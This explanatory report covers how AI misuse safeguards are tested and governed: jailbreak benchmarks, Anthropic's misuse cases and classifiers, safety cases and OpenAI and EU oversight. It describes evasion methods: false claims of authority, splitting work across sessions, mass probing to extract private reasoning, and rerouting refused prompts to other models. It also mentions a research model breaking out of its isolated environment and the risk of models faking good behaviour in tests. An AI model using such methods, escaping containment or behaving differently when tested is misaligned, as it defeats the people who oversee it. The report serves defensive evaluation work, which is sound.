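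Measuring an attacker's effort avoids some of these problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost figure is easier to connect with a real threat than a percentage of prompts. But it can become outdated quickly, because a jailbreak that took weeks to find costs almost nothing to use once somebody publishes it.

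### Old attacks and leaked test questions

A fixed collection becomes less useful as attackers invent new methods. It can also leak into training data, so a model may learn to refuse the test prompts without becoming harder to jailbreak. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) archived its attacks openly despite this risk, so that other researchers could reproduce results and compare new defences. This helped research, but a developer can train on anything in the archive.

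MLCommons keeps its disguised prompts, templates and code private, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. This reduces leakage and avoids giving criminals working attacks. The protection is incomplete in version 1.0 because all 264 underlying requests came from a public set, so a developer could have trained on the undisguised versions, deliberately or not. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from a set it has kept private.

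Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. MLCommons found and disclosed one itself. It had meant to exclude models used to create attacks, but one attack used a Qwen model that was also among the eight tested systems. Testers had also used this model to choose attack settings, so its result may be unfairly poor. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the attack would not change the model's grade, and they plan to check for such overlaps before future runs.

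Adding new attacks can keep a collection from becoming outdated. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn research papers on jailbreaks into working test code. For 30 attacks, the success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 0.26 percentage points, though individual attacks may have differed by more because differences in opposite directions cancel in that average. Even so, published attacks can now be added without someone rebuilding them by hand.

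But if the attacks change every year, scores from different years don't measure the same thing. The best solution is to run a fixed set and a new set together. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the old prompts but on 12% of new prompts that use the same methods of attack. If the new prompts are equally difficult, the model has probably learned the old ones, and the developer needs better general training. If it instead fails on 1% of both but on 12% of prompts that use newly invented methods, the collection is out of date, and the developer needs to add new types of attack to its test. Companies can also add attacks their own users have tried, which outsiders don't have.

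### Scores in standards and contracts

A corpus score can serve as a minimum condition for release or purchase, since a system that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to withstand new ones. It can also serve as a regression test, but it cannot show that successful misuse will be rare, because people who misuse a system are not limited to the attacks in the corpus. Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

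Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations using ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, set a maximum resilience gap for each hazard before release. The version 1.0 results show why this limit could mislead buyers who put it in a contract. Under attack, the unsafe rates for suicide and self-harm and for violent crimes were almost the same, at 16.05% and 16.67%. With a maximum gap of ten points, the models would pass on suicide and self-harm and fail on violent crimes, only because they were already worse at handling plain requests about suicide. Buyers can avoid this problem by limiting the unsafe rate under attack instead.

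MLCommons' grades are unsuitable for a different reason. All but the top grade, which requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, depend on how a system compares with a reference system. If the reference system gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, a system that does so 14% of the time earns a "Good". This comparison helps someone choosing between products, but a standard should not become more lenient because MLCommons has picked a weaker reference system.

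A workable clause would name the benchmark version and limit the unsafe rate for each category of attack, for example to below 1% with 95% confidence. That requires about 300 independent trials in each category without a failure, or about 475 with one. People would have to check every answer the judge flags, because even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly fail a safe system about 95% of the time on a 300-trial test that allows no failures. People should also check a sample of the answers the judge passes, and the clause should limit false refusals.

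The buyer should also limit how often the developer can repeat the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer can take the test ten times with new prompts and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The contract should therefore require the developer to report every attempt. It should also require a separate exercise in which skilled attackers adapt to the system, and set a deadline for fixing the problems they find.

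Version 1.0 is not yet accurate enough for such a clause. MLCommons said in its guidance on version 0.5 that the judge's error rates were unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, and the newer judge has similar error rates. For version 1.0, MLCommons also withholds each system's results by hazard and by type of attack, which a contract would need, because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for them. It plans a new judge and a larger set of human-checked answers for version 1.1. Until then, a buyer could use the private attacks under a controlled-access agreement, if MLCommons allows it, and pay people to judge the answers.

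## Anthropic's safeguards: from observed abuse to filters and repeat tests

A public benchmark contains attacks researchers know about, but a company that runs a model as an online service can also see what its own users try. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a team that investigates misuse and publishes reports on it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone, disrupt it by banning accounts, strengthen the safeguards, and share the findings. The fifth step includes improving classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmful or harmless, but the list doesn't include testing whether the improvement worked.

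### Two incidents, from detection to the next release

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) reports at least 17 possible victims, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands above $500,000. In standing instructions to the agent, the criminal falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. Like the refund agent described earlier, Claude could not verify the claim from the conversation.

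Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the second incident, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

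| Step | Data extortion, 2025 | Guided weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Not explained | An internal investigation into suspected weapons development |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes, but the group already had a simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
| New detectors | A classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method | Classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives |
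| Policy change | None linked to the case | None reported; the policy already prohibited weapons development |
| Tests before the next release | None linked to the case | New tests of what models can do, but none reported of the safeguards |

The bans are the best-documented step. The status of the extortion classifier is less clear. Anthropic wrote in the full report that it had begun developing one, but in the shorter announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), that it had developed one. Neither gives an error rate.

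Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), dated 15 August, added a section that prohibits breaking into computers and networks, and cited the company's threat report from March. Anthropic made this change because of abuse it had seen in earlier cases, not because of the extortion case.

The new weapons tests measure abilities such as engineering a drone to strike a moving target, so they do not show whether the new classifiers would have stopped the group in Yemen.

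Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it updated its classifiers and other detectors as a result. This analysis is closer to a misuse case than blocking a single campaign would be, because Anthropic was looking for behaviour that different attackers share.

### Tests that Anthropic repeats

Anthropic runs some of the same misuse tests on successive models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with that model in September 2025, reports results for 150 malicious coding requests. Without additional safeguards, the new model failed on two of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had failed on about 16. This is a regression test, but Anthropic had already used it on the Claude 4 models in May 2025, so it probably did not come from the extortion case.

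Another test in the same document found that Sonnet 4.5 was worse than Sonnet 4 at refusing ordinary-sounding requests to improve files that secretly contained malware. It refused 52% of these requests, while Sonnet 4 refused 77%. However, the newer model was better at refusing openly malicious requests and at helping with legitimate security work. Anthropic repeated the test with two safeguards from the finished product: extra instructions and a reminder to check each file for malware. With both, Sonnet 4.5 refused 96% and Sonnet 4 refused 95%. Anthropic decided to keep the safeguards. If it had tested only the finished product, it might have missed how heavily Sonnet 4.5 depended on them.

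Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, argue that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations must fix what they find and verify the fix. Together, these arguments support retesting fixes in later releases. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible. A developer should therefore run a test several times on both the old and new versions before treating a small difference as a regression.

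Later results are harder to compare. *Claude Code*, an online summary of a later system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of legitimate and dual-use tasks (dual-use tasks could serve either attack or defence). It gives only one figure for malicious requests, so readers cannot tell whether the weakness with hidden malware came back.

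Anthropic also carries protections over from one model to another. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. Such a protection would also need a test and a pass threshold to count as a standing requirement. Anthropic published scores but no threshold for the coding tests on Sonnet 4.5.

### How a written rule becomes a filter

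*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains filters from a "constitution", here a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the list permits high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories help keep the filter from refusing every question about chemistry.

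The training has three main stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers for every category on the list.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks.
3. Engineers train two classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of harmless text.

The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, estimating after each token (a word or part of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. With a threshold of 0.5 and estimates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, the answer would stop at the third token.

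Anthropic can respond to a newly discovered misuse by adding a line to the list. After the Yemen case, for example, it could forbid "software that steers a munition towards a target" and permit "autopilots for hobby drones". It would then generate examples of both, retrain the classifiers and repeat the older tests to check whether the new rule had caused more false refusals. Anthropic has not said whether it built its weapons classifiers this way.

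### Attacks blocked, false refusals and computing cost

The 2025 results come from two systems. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no one got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would. But the prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests.

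The second system was practical enough for real use. In an automated test it refused more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were made on the first system, so they are not evidence about the second.

Anthropic's researchers later found attacks that got past the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. They counted a breach as serious if an attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered at least half as fully as an unprotected model would answer them. The old design had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts and the new one had two in 226,000, about half the rate. However, the counts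 are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four serious breaches on average, and would produce two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one costs about a third as much, checks everything, and passes the most suspicious 10% to the large one. Compared with using the large classifier on every exchange, the cost is

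1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on and does not refuse them. In the final version, a probe replaces it, which is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes. The final system costs one fortieth as much as the single large classifier, which costs 1.5 times as much as the old pair. If the old pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds roughly 23.7% × 1.5 / 40, or 0.9%.

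In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is 3,800 per million. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so neither figure is a count of false refusals alone.

Human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding an attack that made it answer all eight questions as fully as an unprotected model would. Paid participants in the bounty programme had also found no such attack on the earlier two-stage version. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort, so whether a test finds an attack depends heavily on who does the testing.

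Even a successful attack may make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack lowered a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, while another lowered it to 49%. Attackers can't count on full-quality help, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces quality less.

The 0.05% figure applies to a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to estimate how often broader filters wrongly flag requests. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and several other subjects. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged request or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. If a wrongly flagged request is passed on, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse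 one.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that false alarms would frustrate some users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that trigger the handover "sometimes comically" broad. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter to allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity, which reduces users' privacy.

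### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

One of Anthropic's cases supports the criticism by Majumdar and colleagues that testing a model by attacking it misses what happens in use. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A red team trying to extract forbidden text from the model would not have found this misuse.

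The Yemen group split its work across sessions so that no single session showed the full purpose. An Iranian malware developer did something similar. Claude refused nine of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work arrived in small pieces. A filter that checks one conversation at a time is poorly suited to such cases, and a list of test prompts will not show whether account monitoring catches them.

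A better test would use whole account histories. Testers could write 50 histories of weapons projects, each spread over 20 sessions, and 50 of legitimate drone companies. They would then measure how many sessions pass before the monitoring flags a weapons project, and how many of the legitimate companies it flags.

Sometimes even the whole history is ambiguous. Two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The biological classifier let most of it through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. This restriction would help with ambiguous requests, but it would exclude honest scientists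 who cannot prove who they are.

Bans also have limits. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with research to make a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and banned the accounts. The operator returned within days. The platform's developers then set it to send other companies' models any prompt that Claude would refuse, and wrote a regression test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude.

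### Removing the knowledge from the model

A developer can also make the model less capable of the misuse, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. This may achieve less than it seems to, because hacking also draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which the developer wants to keep.

Anthropic's research on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the answers it learned from contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it wants to stop other companies from distilling Claude without permission.

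One advantage of data removal is that it is harder to undo than a filter. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out a separate filter, as with open image generators, but they would have to train the missing knowledge back in. However, data removal affects every user. A company can relax a filter for a verified security team, but it can't restore lost knowledge for one customer without training another version of the model. Filters and monitoring are easier to correct if a company keeps its model on its own servers. Data removal is worth doing for a company that releases its weights, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

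### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on this kind of work, known as AI 800-1. NIST published the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025, and its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists NIST as still processing the comments. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) also treats the guidance as a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

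The draft is mainly for the companies that first develop a model. According to the summary in TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), it recommends that they anticipate, measure and reduce the risk of misuse throughout the model's life. This includes working out who might misuse the model and how, evaluating it, managing the risk at release, monitoring use afterwards, responding to misuse and disclosing information about it. Anthropic's threat reports are good evidence of monitoring and response, but much weaker evidence of evaluation after the response, which would show whether a new safeguard stops the misuse that prompted it. Because the guidance is voluntary, a developer that omits this step faces no penalty under it.

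### Secrecy and outside checks

Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some details. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to learn which would extract the model's private reasoning. The company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An attacker who knew exactly how the detectors worked would need fewer attempts. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for this reason. In its biological cases, Anthropic also withheld the names of institutions and pathogens, partly to protect scientists who may have meant no harm.

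Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims. Anthropic repeatedly writes that it used its findings to improve its safeguards, but it does not report how much misuse the improved safeguards stop. It also chooses which cases to publish and describes them as notable and novel rather than typical, so nobody can use them to calculate how often the safeguards fail. The reports do include failures, such as a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. But readers learn about such a failure only if Anthropic finds it and discloses it.

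The company could avoid much of this conflict by publishing results without the attacks. The written rules need not always be secret either, since Sharma and colleagues published their full constitutions. Anthropic already numbers its cases, and the extortion case is GTG-2002. The next system card could state when the new detector for that case went into service and how it performed. It might report, for example, that the detector caught 388 of 400 new variations on the case and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,000 requests from genuine security testers. An examiner bound by confidentiality could inspect the prompts, as MLCommons allows for its private ones, and confirm the figures.

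Most attackers will try repeatedly whether or not Anthropic publishes a failure rate of 3%, though publishing it would tell them that persistence might work. If the rate is too high to publish safely, Anthropic could give it to the examiner immediately and publish it after the repair.

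## Safety cases for safeguards against misuse

Suppose an examiner learns that a detector caught 388 of 400 attacks. To decide whether the developer may release the model, the examiner also needs to know who is likely to attack it, how often they will try and how much harm one successful attack would do. A safety case sets out in writing the reasoning that leads from these facts to the decision, so that other people can check it for mistakes.

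### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for the refund agent described earlier might contain the following, with invented figures:

- The claim is what the shop wants to establish, for example that false claims of authority will cost it no more than $2,000 a year.
- The argument connects the claim to the evidence. The payment software rejects any late refund without a recorded approval, so a customer gains nothing by persuading the agent.
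- The evidence is 400 test conversations in which the agent paid no unapproved refund.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that supervisors approve only genuine cases.
- Counter-evidence is anything that weakens the case. Last month a customer talked a junior supervisor into entering an approval.

Another 400 clean conversations would not make up for that last item, because they don't test what supervisors do. In a longer case, the writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check.

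Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use and environment. A safety case for a model used as an office assistant therefore doesn't carry over to the same model with access to a company's bank account.

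The easiest safety case to make about misuse is that the model is too weak to help with the harm in question, because this argument requires only tests of the model's capabilities. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will keep people from using that capability.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how to build that argument. The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published the principles in February 2025. They have five steps:

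1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. A developer can start from its usage policy. "Users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model".
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
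3. Collect evidence that they work, from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will invent new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let third parties criticise the result.

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the system, as a misuse case does. But the institute's example has no threshold, so the developer could choose one after seeing the results.

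### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold as a fixed amount of added expected harm per year, measured in deaths or money. A hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards, will not exceed that amount. The case concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Capability tests have already shown that the assistant could help them if it had no safeguards.

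Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). A curve for each red teamer shows how many requests they completed over time.

The time it takes to get an answer past the safeguards is a better measure for this purpose than an attack success rate. Someone planning a serious crime needs a series of answers and will work on the plan for only so long. If safeguards make each answer take long enough to get, most people will run out of time or patience, even though every safeguard can fail.

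Constantly banning red teamers' accounts would make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A different team estimates how long a ban would delay a real attacker.

A red team that makes little effort would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors chosen for their skill, with at least the information and resources a novice would have. The contractors would earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards, hold no shares in the developer, and be replaced if they did much worse than the others. They could also attempt the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, which a real attacker often couldn't do.

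The next stage is an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to the existing danger. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed without the assistant, and how much damage a success would do. Capability tests show how much the unprotected assistant would raise the chance of success. The red team's curves then show how much of that advantage the safeguards take away. In simplified form:

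added harm = attempts × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − average chance without any assistant)

Both averages depend on how long people persist.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people attempt a certain crime, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Sixty of them will spend 30 days on it, thirty will spend 60 days and ten will spend 120 days. Their chances depend on how many days of useful work they complete:

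| Days of useful work | Chance of success without the assistant | Chance with the unprotected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 120 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 240 | 2% | 10% |

The red team finds that every day of useful work with the assistant costs another day spent on the safeguards. Someone who persists for 120 days therefore completes only 60 days of useful work, and their chance of success falls from 4% to 1%. The expected number of successes a year is:

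with the safeguarded assistant: 60 × 0 + 30 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.13

without any assistant: 60 × 0 + 30 × 0.0005 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.065

The assistant adds 0.065 successes a year, or $6.5 million in expected damage. If the developer set its limit at $10 million a year beforehand, the claim holds.

The next table changes one assumption at a time by a factor of two. The chances of success in the evasion row are linearly interpolated between the values in the first table.

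| Change | Successes with the safeguarded assistant | Successes without any assistant | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.065 | $6.5 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.26 | 0.13 | $13 million |
| Twice the damage per success | 0.13 | 0.065 | $13 million |
| Getting past the safeguards takes half as long | 0.34 | 0.065 | $27.5 million |
| People persist twice as long | 0.76 | 0.38 | $38 million |

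Every change pushes the result over the limit, but changing persistence has the largest effect because the chance of success rises steeply with time. The red team can't measure persistence, which is estimated from a survey of experts. A developer could run a flawless red-team exercise and still underestimate the added harm nearly sixfold if the experts misjudged how persistent criminals are.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still prefer an uncertain model to none. This preference is reasonable if the developer publishes a table like the one above alongside the single figure of $6.5 million, so that readers can see which estimate to challenge.

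Choosing pessimistic values throughout is a partial remedy. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The drawback is false alarms. If the experts in the example doubled their estimate of persistence to be safe, the developer would have to hold back an assistant that may be well within the limit.

### How monitoring reopens the case

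An estimate made before release becomes outdated as more people look for weaknesses. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, and may pay members of the public for jailbreaks they report. It adds each new result to its uplift model. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. In the worked example above, this would raise the added harm from $6.5 million to $69.5 million a year, but not immediately, because people would still need weeks or months to carry out an attempt. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit, which left the developer time to act.

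This result depends on the parameters the researchers chose and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. News of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people, and the risk would then cross the limit sooner.

The method also suits only slow crimes that require a lot of help. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The method doesn't cover Grok's sexualised images, for example, because one request was enough to produce an image, so a one-month grace period would have been far too long.

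### Where the example is weakest

The written case has three main claims: the assistant can increase the risk only by helping novices in one particular way, that risk remains below the limit if the safeguards and procedures stay in place, and they will stay in place.

Some evidence under these branches is concrete, such as the rule that red teamers hold no shares. But at several important points the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", including for the claims that the test requests are representative and that the experts' own estimates are conservative. A reviewer who doubts an expert's figure for persistence would find nothing there to examine. The developer could add how many experts it asked, how much they disagreed and what they based their answers on.

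Another branch of the safety case is the claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Part of the evidence is that the language models of early 2025 did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to establish this again for each more capable model.

The outline has labels for claims and evidence but none for counter-evidence. A developer that copied the format could omit a failed test without leaving a visible gap.

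### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

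These guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents where a model did something its developers did not intend. They concern what a model might do during training. A safety case for releasing the model would also have to cover what users might do with it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the path from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release. The company tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July and got into Hugging Face's systems.

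Each stage relies on different protections, so the safety argument has to change too. Isolation is important during research but helps little once the public can use the model. Before release, an automated system tests the robustness of the most advanced models again by attacking them, and OpenAI publishes the results. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse that spans several accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm.

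The company's leaders decide whether a safety argument is good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee isn't responsible for launching products, but it depends on the company for its information.

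OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It also sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Access matters because an assessor who sees only a finished safety case can check its logic but can't find test results it omits.

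### What the EU's code of practice asks

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to produce something close to a safety case. The chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to evaluate these models for serious misuse and to test whether people can get round the safeguards. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found none. They must report serious incidents and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

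OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company handles four kinds of risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI treats the capabilities it finds in a single round of tests as a minimum, because users may later get more out of the model. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may act as though the model has.

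When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". These conditions are the most useful part for people monitoring a model after release, who can use them to decide what to measure and when to reopen the decision. In the worked example, one condition might be that getting past the safeguards takes less than 0.9 days for each day of useful work, because the added harm would then soon pass the $10 million limit.

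The framework is less developed for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right, since Anthropic's case of the fraudulent dating apps showed that each message can look ordinary. But a developer that relies on monitoring has to accept that some people will be harmed before it acts.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A risk owner manages a particular risk, and assurance staff check whether that management works. Companies must say who has each responsibility and provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a misuse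 safeguard, assurance staff should be able to rerun the red team's tests, because if they relied on the risk owner's summary, the owner would be assessing their own work.

A company can point to the code to help show that it complies with the AI Act, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which in EU law comes only from harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament, the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to such standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

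### Checklist or argument

With a checklist, every developer answers the same questions. It is quick to complete, makes companies easy to compare and keeps teams from forgetting a step, but whoever writes it has to know the right questions in advance. A developer can correctly answer yes to "Does the developer ban accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests?" even if an attacker can replace a banned account in five minutes. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer would have to estimate how long the replacement takes and add that time to the total.

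This makes a safety case better suited to new systems, whose dangers may not appear on any list. A developer whose assistant gains the ability to send payments can add a claim about payments without waiting for a committee to revise the form. But safety cases are hard to compare, and they take skill to write and read. The best arrangement combines a safety case with a standard form. The AI Security Institute does this by offering developers a template of questions along with its principles. A regulator could use such questions to check that a case covers the basics, then spend most of its time on the argument.

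Because authors can choose the argument, they can also steer it towards the conclusion they want. They usually write a safety case to show that a system is safe, and they often work for the company that built it. Even honest authors are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because its last four caused no disaster.

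### Remedies for a biased argument

Independent review is the most common proposal. The AI Security Institute recommends it, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI wants US federal law to require independent technical assessments. OpenAI also supported a California bill with independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. The Nimrod case shows the risk of relying on review alone. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser had supported the work without reading the contractor's reports. Reviewers need time, access and a duty to say what they checked.

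Clymer and colleagues address the problem earlier, by paying red teamers to find failures. This gives some of the people who produce the evidence an incentive opposite to the developer's. It doesn't change the incentives of those who choose the experts or write the final argument, so a developer could also pay a second team to write the strongest case against release.

A duty to record doubts would require the authors to list failed tests, expert disagreements and the assumptions they trust least. In the worked example, the first entry should be the estimate of how long people persist. OpenAI's practice of recording when a justification may stop holding partly meets this duty, although it concerns future changes more than present doubts. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" as a simpler reminder.

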